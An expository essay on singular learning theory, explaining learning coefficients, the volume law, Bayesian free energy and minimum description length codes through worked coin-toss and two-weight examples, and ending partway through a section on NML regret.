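# Singular learning theory, minimum description length and simplicity bias

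## What do "simple", "short" and "degenerate" mean?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe introduced its central quantity, the learning coefficient, in 2001, and he and his students and collaborators built most of the theory over the next two decades.

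In singular learning theory, a good solution is called simple if its learning coefficient is small, which means the parameters have a lot of room to change before the predictions become noticeably worse. Four other traditions use the same word. For a Bayesian statistician, a simple model concentrates its probability on few possible datasets, so it gives a high probability to the observed data if they are among them (the Bayesian Occam's razor). In the minimum description length tradition, a simple account of some data lets a sender transmit the data in few bits. In PAC-Bayes theory, a simple solution is one that a random draw of the parameters is more likely to hit, and the theory's guarantees about error on new data are tighter for such solutions. In the theory of computation, a simple object is one that a short program can print. These ideas are related, but we can't say how closely without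 first defining what each of them measures.

### Loss, prior and posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. A neural network's parameters are its weights. A setting of d weights is a point w in d-dimensional space, and for each input x, the network with weights w assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to every possible output y.

Bayesian statistics adds a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over settings that the statistician chooses before looking at any data. After n data points, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each setting by the probability which that setting gives to the data. The formula is easier to read in terms of the log loss, the average of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over the n data points, written Lₙ(w):

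posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w))

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a language model, is a log loss, and mean squared error is equivalent to a log loss if the noise is Gaussian. Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss have a large effect as n grows.

As the amount of data grows, Lₙ(w) converges to the population loss L(w), the average loss under the true distribution q. This loss equals S + K(w). The entropy S is the loss of q itself and does not depend on w. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence K(w) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model at w matches q. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads probability 0.6, the KL divergence is about 0.02. After a thousand tosses, the posterior weight of 0.6 relative to 0.5 has typically fallen by a factor of about e²⁰, or several hundred million.

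### Why a probability is a code length

Suppose a sender transmits symbols as strings of 0s and 1s, one after another, with no separators. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends if no codeword is the beginning of another, and this requirement makes short codewords expensive. If the sender uses the codeword 0, every other codeword has to start with 1, so half of all possible strings are gone. A codeword of length ℓ uses up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of them, and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities also add up to 1. The sender can therefore give a symbol of probability p the share p of the strings, and then 2^(−ℓ) = p, or

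ℓ = −log₂ p bits.

If four symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths of exactly −log₂ p, and messages average 1.75 bits per symbol. When −log₂ p is not a whole number, the sender can encode a long sequence as a single message, and rounding up then adds less than one bit to the whole sequence. Every such code also defines a distribution, by classical results of Kraft and McMillan that Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) recall in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

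The log loss is therefore the average code length per symbol when sender and receiver both have the network at w. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The KL divergence is the part of that length that is wasted because the network's probabilities differ from the true ones. For example, a sender who ignored the probabilities above and used two bits for every symbol would use an average of 0.25 bits per symbol more than necessary, which is exactly the KL divergence between the true distribution and the uniform one.

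The rule also applies to the parameters. If sender and receiver share a prior, telling the receiver that the parameters lie in a particular region takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the region's prior mass, the total prior probability inside it. A region with prior mass 1/1024 takes ten bits, and a region with more prior mass takes fewer.

### Regular and singular models

Much of classical statistics assumes that changing the parameters always changes the distribution. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) follows Watanabe in splitting this into two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite (equivalently, for this matrix, invertible) everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to a tiny move in each direction of parameter space, and it is not invertible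 where some move has no first-order effect. A model that meets both conditions is called regular, and any other model is called singular.

Neural networks are clearly singular, because different weights can produce the same function. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so one can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's behaviour. If this were the only redundancy, one could factor it out and keep using the classical theory. But in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on applying the theory to deep learning, told Filan that these generic symmetries are the boring part. The interesting redundancy varies across parameter space, because different solutions leave different weights unused.

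A model with one weight can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose its output is Gaussian noise around the mean w³. Different weights give different means, so the first condition holds. But near w = 0 a small change in the weight changes the mean by a far smaller amount, and the Fisher information at 0 is zero, so the model is singular. If the true mean is 1, however, the best weight is w = 1, where the loss curves upward like a parabola and classical theory describes the large-sample behaviour well. This is why Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, applies "regular" and "singular" to the pair of model and truth. By his definition, the pair is regular when the true mean is 1 and singular when it is 0.

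The weight at w = 0 is also a clear example of degeneracy, which means that the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or not at all, along some directions in parameter space. When the true mean is 0, the excess loss is proportional to w⁶, so it is very flat near w = 0 even though its minimum is a single point.

### The volume law

Choose a loss tolerance ε and collect every setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. This is the near-optimal set. It shrinks as ε does, and the central geometric fact of singular learning theory gives the rate:

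prior mass of the near-optimal set ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

Here c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number between 1 and d. The law requires a bounded parameter space, a prior that is smooth and positive around the best settings, and a loss that is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A ReLU unit has a kink, so the loss of a ReLU network may not be analytic.

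Three small models illustrate the symbols. Each has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that range from −1 to 1. The prior is uniform on this square, so a region's prior mass is its area divided by 4. In each model the outputs are Gaussian with variance 1/2 and the true mean is 0, so the excess loss is exactly the square of the model's mean.

**The bowl, w₁² + w₂².** The model has two outputs, with means w₁ and w₂. The near-optimal set is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so its prior mass is (π/4)·ε. This gives λ = 1 and m = 1.

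**The trough, w₁².** The model has one output with mean w₁, and w₂ has no effect on it. The near-optimal set is the strip where w₁ lies between −√ε and √ε. The strip is 2√ε wide and 2 high, so its prior mass is √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

**The cross, w₁²·w₂².** The model has one output with mean w₁·w₂, which makes it a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer and a constant input of 1. The loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the best settings form both axes of the square. By symmetry it is enough to look at the quarter where both weights are positive. If w₂ is at most √ε, every w₁ is near-optimal, and these settings contribute √ε to the prior mass. If w₂ is larger, w₁ has to stay below √ε/w₂, and integrating this from w₂ = √ε to w₂ = 1 contributes √ε·log(1/√ε). In total

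prior mass = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

For small ε the logarithm dominates, so λ = 1/2, m = 2 and c = 1/2.

| Loss tolerance ε | Bowl | Trough | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.00785 | 0.1 | 0.330 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0000785 | 0.01 | 0.0561 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000000785 | 0.001 | 0.00791 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the trough's mass falls by a factor of 100 and the cross's by a factor of about 42, although both have λ = 1/2. The cross loses less because its arms widen near the centre. Each band in which w₂ grows by a factor of e contributes the same mass, √ε, and there are ½ log(1/ε) such bands between √ε and 1. As the tolerance drops, the arms get thinner, but new bands near the centre make up for part of the loss.

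Fitting a pure power law to only the first and last entries for the cross gives an exponent of 0.41, but the true exponent is 0.5. The learning coefficient is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and a measurement at any finite tolerance mixes it with the logarithm and the constant.

By the code-length rule, λ is also a number of bits. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines it as the number of extra bits needed, in the limit, to specify a parameter with half the excess loss. This is one bit for the bowl and half a bit for the trough. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, because halving the tolerance narrows the near-optimal set by a factor of √2 in each direction, and each factor of √2 adds half a bit. Watanabe proved that λ is also the coefficient of log n in the free energy, which is the negative log of the probability that the model and prior together give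 to n data points. Urdshals and colleagues proved that λ sets the leading overhead of a code for the data.

When the near-optimal set is not a disc or a strip, λ can still be calculated directly if the loss is a product of powers and the prior is uniform. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives a formula for any number of weights. For two weights with loss w₁^a · w₂^b, λ is the smaller of 1/a and 1/b, and the multiplicity is 2 if they tie and 1 if they do not. An exponent of 0 is left out of the comparison. The trough has exponents 2 and 0, so λ is 1/2 with multiplicity 1, while the cross has exponents 2 and 2, so λ is 1/2 with multiplicity 2. The bowl is a sum, but in polar coordinates it becomes r², and the element of area becomes r·dr·dθ. The general formula takes the extra factor r into account and gives λ = (1 + 1)/2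 = 1. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic loss and implies that λ is always rational. The coordinates can be hard to find, and exact values are known for only a limited list of models, including deep linear networks.

Replacing one smooth positive prior with another changes c but not λ or m. But a prior that is zero at the best settings can change λ. Watanabe's review gives the example of Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice in classical statistics. It is zero at singularities and makes λ at least d/2 even in a singular model, so the advantage of degeneracy disappears.

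### One solution at a time

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a solution is the exponent λ computed only from the parameters in a small ball around that solution, in which no parameter has lower loss. Because the LLC is defined for each solution, we can use it to compare two trained networks or two minima of the same loss, unlike the learning coefficient, which is a single number for the whole model.

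In conversation with Filan, Murfet gives an example with ten weights. Around one minimum the loss is a sum of ten squares, and the LLC is 5. Around another, with slightly higher loss, it is a sum of eight squares, which leaves two weights free, and the LLC is 4. In both cases, twice the LLC is the number of weights that affect the loss near the minimum, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) accordingly uses 2λ as a "local effective dimension". This dimension can be a fraction. Lau and colleagues plot the loss w₁²·w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4 at the origin, so its effective dimension there is 1/2.

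The LLC is a property of a setting of the weights in a given architecture, and knowing what the network does on every input is not enough to determine it. For example, the loss above arises if the model's mean output is w₁·w₂² and the true mean is 0. At the setting (0, ½), the loss behaves like a multiple of w₁², and the LLC is 1/2. At (½, 0), it behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴, and the LLC is 1/4. Both settings have a mean output of zero for every input, so they compute the same function.

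Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, because such a change can stretch volumes only by a bounded factor, which affects only c. Measures of flatness based on the curvature of the loss lack this property, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature without changing the function.

### Functions, algorithms and programs

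Here, a function is input-output behaviour, and an algorithm is one way of computing it. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function they compute, does not show which algorithm the weights carry out.

The standard example is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), trained small networks on such sums and found two methods. Both start by placing the numbers a and b on a circle, at angles ka and kb for some frequency k. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points so that the angles add, and gives each candidate answer c the score cos(k(a+b−c)). The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a+b)/2, and the next layer doubles this angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes*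 (2024) gives the resulting score as |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)). Both scores peak at c = a + b, so the two algorithms compute the same function if only the final answers are compared. Their scores differ, because a Pizza score is weaker when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. It is zero when they are exactly opposite, and the network then needs other frequencies to answer.

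Whether two networks use different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem and differ only in lower-level details.

Wang and Murfet train transformers to classify strings of brackets, on data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The rules are different functions that agree on the training data but disagree on other strings, such as ")(". A preference for one rule therefore affects the answers on new inputs, whereas a preference between Clock and Pizza might never affect the answers.

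Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity without reference to a statistical model. It is defined using a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. Ordinary programming languages with unlimited memory all qualify. For a universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity C(x; U) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very short program, while a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. To apply the definition to a function with finitely many inputs, one can take x to be the list of its outputs.

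The choice of machine changes the length by no more than a constant. Given two universal machines U and V, write an interpreter for U that runs on V. Put it in front of the shortest U-program for x, and the result prints x on V. The same works in the other direction, so

|C(x; U) − C(x; V)| ≤ k,

where k is the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on x. For long strings k is negligible. For short ones it can swamp everything, because one can always build a machine on which some chosen string has a one-bit program. No algorithm computes C exactly for all strings, either; an ordinary file compressor gives only an upper bound.

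Lau and colleagues distinguish Kolmogorov complexity from the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC measures how much information it takes to push a particular model to a particular solution, while Kolmogorov complexity is meant to describe the task itself. Work on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to favour simple solutions among those that fit the data, often moves between such senses of "simple". In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain why networks favour simple functions using a two-part code, in which the sender first sends a description of the hypothesis and then the data given that hypothesis. This explanation works only if the simple functions are also the hypotheses with short codes. The question is whether the senses below agree, and for which models.

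| "Simple" as | Quantity | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few effective parameters | 2λ, or twice the LLC | A model and a true distribution, or one trained solution | The architecture, the true distribution and the zeros of the prior |
| Short code for the data | Description length | A dataset | The code that sender and receiver share |
| Large prior mass | −log of the prior mass | A region of parameter space, such as all settings that compute one function | The prior and the loss tolerance |
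| Short program | Kolmogorov complexity | A string, or a function written out as one | The universal machine, up to a constant |

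## How does Bayesian inference penalise complexity?

Bayes' rule usually gives more probability to the simpler of two models that fit the data equally well, even though it has no term for complexity. It does this because it scores a model by its average fit over the prior, not by its best fit. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times. One model fixes the probability of heads at 1/2, and the other leaves it free, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The free model gives every number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101, or about 0.0099. The fixed model gives 0.080 to exactly 50 heads, 0.011 to 60 and 0.00002 to 70. So 50 heads favour the fixed model by a factor of eight, 60 heads are about equally probable under both models, and 70 heads favour the free model by a factor of more than 400.

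With 60 heads, the free model's best fit is a bias of 0.6, which gives the observed tosses 7.5 times the probability that a fair coin gives them. But most biases between 0 and 1 fit 60 heads badly, so the average probability over all biases is only 12% of that peak. The free model's score is therefore 0.12 × 7.5, or about 0.9, times the fixed model's score.

This average is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood:

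evidence = ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w)) dw

The free energy Fₙ is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a lower free energy is a better score. If two models start with equal prior probability, the difference between their free energies is the logarithm of the posterior odds.

### The regular case

For a regular model with plenty of data, only settings close to the best one, ŵ, contribute to the integral. Near ŵ the loss is approximately quadratic. Let vᵢ be the displacement from ŵ along the i-th principal direction of the loss surface, and hᵢ the curvature in that direction. Then

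Lₙ(w) ≈ Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ · (h₁v₁² + … + h_d·v_d²)

The integral splits into d Gaussian integrals, and the i-th equals √(2π / (n·hᵢ)). The prior hardly changes over so small a region, so it contributes the factor φ(ŵ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

Fₙ ≈ n · Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) · log n + constant

where the constant is −log φ(ŵ) + ½ · Σ log(hᵢ/2π). Each parameter adds ½ log n, because the range of good values along each direction shrinks like 1/√n while the prior stays as wide as before. For the coin with 60 heads, the curvature is 1/(0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.2, and √(2π/417) is 0.12, which matches the exact average.

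Dropping the constant leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978. Statisticians use it to choose between models without computing any integral. It penalises every parameter equally, even one that has no effect.

### The singular case

If some direction is flat, the curvature hᵢ is zero and the Gaussian integral is infinite. The volume law gives the answer instead. Leave out sampling noise for the moment, and let K(w) be the excess loss at w and V(ε) the prior mass of the near-optimal set at tolerance ε. Because exp(−n·K) is the integral of e^(−t) over all t above n·K, and n·K(w) ≤ t exactly when w lies in the near-optimal set at tolerance t/n,

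∫ φ(w) · exp(−n · K(w)) dw = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) · V(t/n) dt

By the volume law, V(t/n) is approximately c · (t/n)^λ · (log n)^(m−1) for large n. The powers of n come out of the integral, and what remains is a number that does not depend on n. The integral is therefore proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is

λ · log n − (m−1) · log log n + constant

The factor e^(−t) makes the contribution from large t negligible, so the tolerances that matter are around 1/n. The penalty is therefore roughly the negative logarithm of the prior mass of all settings whose excess loss is at most 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues use a tolerance of the same order in their two-part code for the data.

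The hard part of the proof is the sampling noise. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022), the measured excess loss on n data points is n·K(w) minus √(n·K(w)) · ξₙ(w), where ξₙ is a random function of order one. To find ξₙ one divides by √K(w), which gives 0/0 at the best settings. In a singular model there are usually infinitely many of these, and the limit can depend on the direction of approach. In the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem provides, the division works out and ξₙ converges to a well-behaved Gaussian process. The noise then changes the free energy only by a random amount that does not grow with n. The full theorem, as Watanabe (2012) states it in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, is

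Fₙ = n · Lₙ(w₀) + λ · log n − (m−1) · log log n + Rₙ

where w₀ is a best setting and Rₙ converges in distribution.

The three models from the previous section each have two weights, so BIC would give them all a penalty of 13.8 nats for a million data points. For the same data size and no sampling noise, the integral gives 14.1 for the bowl, 7.0 for the trough and 5.0 for the cross. The cross has a smaller penalty than the trough because of its multiplicity.

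A parameter can also count as a fraction. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives an example in which someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice, and both coins are actually fair. One parameter of the model shifts the average bias of the coins, and the other moves their biases apart while keeping the average fixed. Moving the biases apart changes the distribution of heads only at second order, so the excess loss grows like the fourth power of that parameter. The parameter therefore counts as half, which gives λ = ½ · (1 + ½) = ¾ and a penalty of ¾ log n, compared with log n under BIC. In general, λ is at most d/2 if the prior is positive at the best settings, so at leading order BIC can overestimate the penalty for a singular model but never underestimate it.

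However, not every singularity lowers the complexity penalty. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks whose activation function raises its input to a power. Some functions that such a network can compute are singular points in the space of all its functions, for instance because two branches of that space cross there. λ is lower at these points than at a typical function only if some change of the weights, other than the rescaling symmetries, has no first-order effect on the network's output; otherwise it is the same. The smallest example of a lower λ is a network that computes b·a²·x², where λ is ½ for every function except the zero function, for which it is ¼.

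The formula requires λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's 2012 paper avoids this problem by averaging n·Lₙ(w) over a flattened posterior, obtained by raising the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n before applying Bayes' rule. The average of n·K(w) over this posterior is about λ/β = λ · log n, so the average of n·Lₙ(w) has the same leading terms as the free energy. This average can be estimated by sampling. Methods for estimating the LLC of a trained network build on this result.

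### Comparing two solutions

The same formula compares solutions inside one model. Divide the parameter space into regions, each around one solution. The evidence is the sum of the integrals over the regions, and the posterior probability of a region is proportional to its integral. Leaving out the smaller terms, a region therefore has the score

n · loss + λ · log n

where the loss is that of its best setting and λ is its LLC. The region with the lowest score dominates the posterior, and the free energy of the whole model is approximately this lowest score. Lakkapragada (2025) uses this form in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*.

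Suppose solution A has an LLC of 10, and solution B has an LLC of 50 but a loss 0.001 nats per sample lower. B has the lower score once 0.001·n exceeds 40·log n, which happens at about 527,000 samples.

| Samples n | B's advantage in fit (nats) | B's extra penalty (nats) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 368 | A ahead by 358 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 424 | A ahead by 384 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 461 | A ahead by 361 |
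| 527,000 | 527 | 527 | level |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 553 | B ahead by 447 |

A's lead grows at first, because each new sample adds 40/n nats to B's extra penalty and only 0.001 to its advantage in fit. The two rates are equal at 40,000 samples, and after that the lead shrinks. If the losses were exactly equal, the odds in favour of A would keep growing like n⁴⁰. So the posterior favours degenerate solutions by an amount that grows like log n. But the fit term grows like n, so any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs this effect.

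The lead changes abruptly, because near the crossing 5,000 more samples multiply the odds in favour of B by about 100 on average. An error of 10 nats in the neglected constants would move the crossing by only about 11,000 samples, or 2%.

Crossings at small n are much less reliable. Suppose B's loss is lower by 0.1 and its LLC is higher by 1, so the formula puts the crossing at 36 samples. A constant of 2 nats in A's favour moves the crossing to 61. With a constant of 2 nats in B's favour, B is ahead at every n and there is no crossing. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports the same problem for small networks that compress six input features into two hidden units. Slight changes in λ or the constants strongly affected the analysis of transitions at low n, and the paper concludes that one cannot be sure those transitions exist.

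### Counting distinguishable distributions

Before singular learning theory existed, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian gave the regular penalty a geometric meaning in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* (1996). He objects to the uniform prior because it depends on how the model is parameterised. A prior that is uniform in x and y is not uniform in polar coordinates, so changing coordinates would change the model's score. He proposes giving equal weight to distributions instead of parameters.

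Jeffreys' prior can be derived by counting distinguishable distributions. Given n samples from one of two distributions, the smallest achievable probability of mistaking one for the other falls roughly as exp(−n · KL), where KL is the divergence between them. Two distributions are therefore practically indistinguishable if their divergence is below about 1/n. Around each parameter setting of a regular model, the indistinguishable settings form a small ellipsoid with volume proportional to n^(−d/2) / √det J, where d is the number of parameters and J is the Fisher information matrix. Giving every such ellipsoid equal weight produces a prior proportional to √det J, which is Jeffreys' prior.

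With this prior, the constant in the regular formula becomes

log V − (d/2) · log 2π − ½ · log(det J / det H)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the best setting, and V is the integral of √det J over the parameter space. V is the total volume of the model, measured so that equal volumes hold equal numbers of distinguishable distributions. For the coin with free bias, V is π, and about 31 steps of one standard error fit between a bias of 0 and 1 after 100 tosses, or 314 after 10,000. Up to a constant, (d/2) · log n + log V is the logarithm of the number of distributions that can be told apart with n samples, so the penalty is higher for a model that could have matched a larger number of datasets. The last term favours models in which many distinguishable distributions lie close to the truth. Balasubramanian calls such models natural, or robust.

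He also derived a crossover between two model families, in which the family with fewer parameters scores better at small n and the more accurate one scores better at large n. In a companion paper, *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions*, he pointed out that the same competition can occur between two solutions within one family.

The formula can fail if the Fisher matrix is singular. In the trough, the second weight has no effect on the distribution, so det J is zero everywhere. V is therefore zero, log V is minus infinity, and Jeffreys' prior is 0/0. In the model with mean w³, det J is zero only at w = 0, and V is finite. But if the true mean is 0, J and H are both zero at the best setting, and the last term contains 0/0. The quadratic approximation behind the formula already fails there, because the excess loss is proportional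 to w⁶.

Balasubramanian knew of this problem and proposed choosing new parameters, some of which run along the degenerate directions, and integrating over those separately. This works for a flat valley such as the trough, but not at the centre of the cross, where two valleys meet and no single set of smooth coordinates runs along both.

The model with mean w³ also shows how much Jeffreys' prior increases the penalty on a degenerate solution. When the true mean is 0, a uniform prior on w gives λ = 1/6. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to w², which is the same as a uniform prior on the mean, and it gives λ = 1/2. With a million samples, the leading penalty is 2.3 nats under the uniform prior and 6.9 under Jeffreys'. A degenerate solution therefore counts as simple only if the prior spreads its probability evenly over weights rather than over distributions. Balasubramanian would regard this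 dependence on the weights as an arbitrary choice of notation. But training a neural network initialises and changes its weights, so a smooth prior over them is the natural starting point for asking which solutions are easy to reach.

### Conditions on the formula

The formula describes the limit in which the model stays fixed and n goes to infinity. How large n must be for the formula to be accurate depends on the curvature of the loss. With a standard Gaussian prior centred on the best setting and a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h adds a penalty of exactly ½ · log(1 + n·h) nats. This penalty is close to zero until n reaches about 1/h, so at finite n a regular model can appear to have fewer parameters than it does.

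An experiment by Lakkapragada probably shows that estimates from limited data can differ from the large-sample limit. It fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points and estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC). Polynomial regression is regular, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, and they were lowest when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada attributes this to singularities, arguing that different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval. But two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so it is more likely that 500 points were too few. If the inputs are uniform between −½ and ½ and the noise has variance 1, it takes tens of trillions of samples to pin down the coefficient of x²⁰. Once the degree reaches 500, there are also more coefficients than data points. Neural networks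 often have more weights than training examples too, and developers enlarge them as the data grow, so the limit may not describe any particular network well.

The theorem also assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution exactly, or that the pair of model and truth is regular. Watanabe warns that otherwise the free energy can behave differently. For example, suppose a model of a fair coin allows only a bias of 0.4 or 0.6. Both options have the same population loss. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, and each surplus toss changes the log-likelihood ratio between the options by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats. Chance therefore gives one option an advantage of about 40 nats, whereas a difference of 1 in λ changes the free energy by only about 9. The advantage from chance grows like √n, which is faster than log n. A language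 model is singular, and almost certainly no setting of its weights matches the true distribution of text, so the theorem does not cover it without further argument.

Finally, the formula describes the exact posterior, whereas gradient-based training produces a single setting of the weights, and the two may not agree. Lakkapragada tested one possible link, that the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to move from one solution to another. Among 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 first memorised the training examples and later generalised. Their transition times had the predicted relation to the change in free energy, but the fit was weak. In 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the relation depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada calls that result inconclusive.

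## How many bits does a singular model need to describe its data?

The free energy Fₙ of a model is also the length of a message that encodes the data. If a sender and a receiver share the model and the prior, they can use the evidence as the probability of the whole dataset, and by the code-length rule the message then takes Fₙ nats. The λ·log n term in Fₙ counts the extra nats this code needs because the sender and receiver don't know the right parameters in advance. The remaining question is whether other sensible codes for the same model also need λ·log n extra nats.

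In 1978, Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which is to prefer the explanation that gives the data the shortest description. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, explain that the central step is to replace each model, which is a family of distributions, with a single distribution. Otherwise one could pick the family's best member after seeing the data, which can make a family look good on any dataset. The probabilities that a single distribution gives to all possible datasets sum to 1, so a high probability for some datasets means a low one for others. There are several ways to choose this distribution, and each gives a different code.

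### Four codes for a hundred coin tosses

Suppose a coin with unknown bias lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. Encoding the sequence would take 97.1 bits if the receiver already knew the best-fitting bias, 0.6. Any real code needs more, and its excess over the code with the best-fitting parameters is called regret. Redundancy is the excess over a code based on the true distribution. In a regular model with d parameters and plenty of data, regret exceeds redundancy by about d/2 nats on average, a gap that does not grow with the sample size n.

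In a two-part code, the sender transmits a setting of the parameters and then the data, encoded with that setting. The sender has to round the parameters, because an arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits. Rounding is still necessary with a prior density, because the density at a point is not a probability, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out. Suppose the sender and receiver are encoding coin tosses and agree on the nine biases 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, as in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. Naming one of them takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If 100 tosses give 65 heads, the best-fitting available bias is 0.6, and the imperfect fit adds another 0.8 bits. A grid of 99 biases would fit better, but naming one of them takes 6.6 bits, so the total is longer. For 10,000 tosses with 65% heads, the imperfect fit of the coarse grid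 adds 76 bits, and the fine grid is clearly better.

In general, encoding each parameter on a grid with spacing h takes log(1/h) nats, and rounding adds a loss proportional to n·h². The sum is smallest when h is proportional to 1/√n, and each parameter then takes ½·log n nats plus a constant.

The Bayesian mixture code uses the evidence, which averages the likelihood over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. With the same weights on the same grid, this code is never longer than the two-part code, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. With a uniform prior on the bias, the regret at 60 heads is 3.04 bits.

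A prequential code encodes each observation with a prediction based on the earlier ones. For a coin, Grünwald and Roos suggest predicting heads with probability (h + ½)/(t + 1) after h heads in t tosses. Predicting with the unsmoothed fraction h/t would give tails zero probability after a first toss of heads, so the first tail would have an infinite code length. The product of the smoothed predictions is exactly the Bayesian mixture with Jeffreys' prior. The same is true for dice, but not for most models.

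The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code starts from the best fit to each possible dataset. For two coin tosses, the best-fitting bias gives heads-heads and tails-tails probability 1, and the two mixed sequences probability ¼ each. These add up to 2.5, so NML divides each by 2.5 to make a distribution. The regret is then log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, whichever sequence occurs. No code can have a smaller regret on every sequence, because its probabilities would add up to more than 1. NML therefore minimises the worst-case regret, provided that the total is finite, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes. For 100 tosses the total is 13.2, which gives a regret of 3.72 bits.

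| Code | Regret at 60 heads (bits) | Regret at 100 heads (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part, nine biases | 3.17 | 18.4 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 3.04 | 6.66 |
| Prequential, smoothed | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| NML | 3.72 | 3.72 |

The NML code has the highest regret at 60 heads, but the lowest when every toss is heads. To use it, the sender must know the length of the data in advance, because the code assigns a probability of 0.4 to starting with two heads if there are only two tosses and 0.397 if there are three. The normalizing total is infinite for many models with unbounded outcomes, including a Gaussian with unknown mean, unless one restricts the parameters or adds a weighting function. Computing the total means fitting the model to every possible dataset, which is infeasible for a deep network. For this reason, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses prequential coding instead.

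### The classical count and where it breaks

For a regular model with d parameters, all four codes have regret (d/2)·log n plus a constant, under conditions that Grünwald and Roos set out. The best-fitting parameters must stay away from the edge of the parameter space, and the grid or the prior must be sensible. In the table, the best bias for 100 heads is 1, which is at the edge, and the mixture with a uniform prior has regret log₂ 101, which is about log n instead of ½·log n. The result is weaker for the prequential code, where it holds only on average and only if the data come from the model. If the data come from another distribution, the factor ½ can change. For example, when a Gaussian model with variance 1 encodes data with variance 4, the regret of the simple prequential code is about 2·log n.

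The constant is known precisely for NML. According to *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015), Clarke and Barron derived it for independent data and Rissanen then extended it to dependent data. The regret is

(d/2) · log(n/2π) + log V

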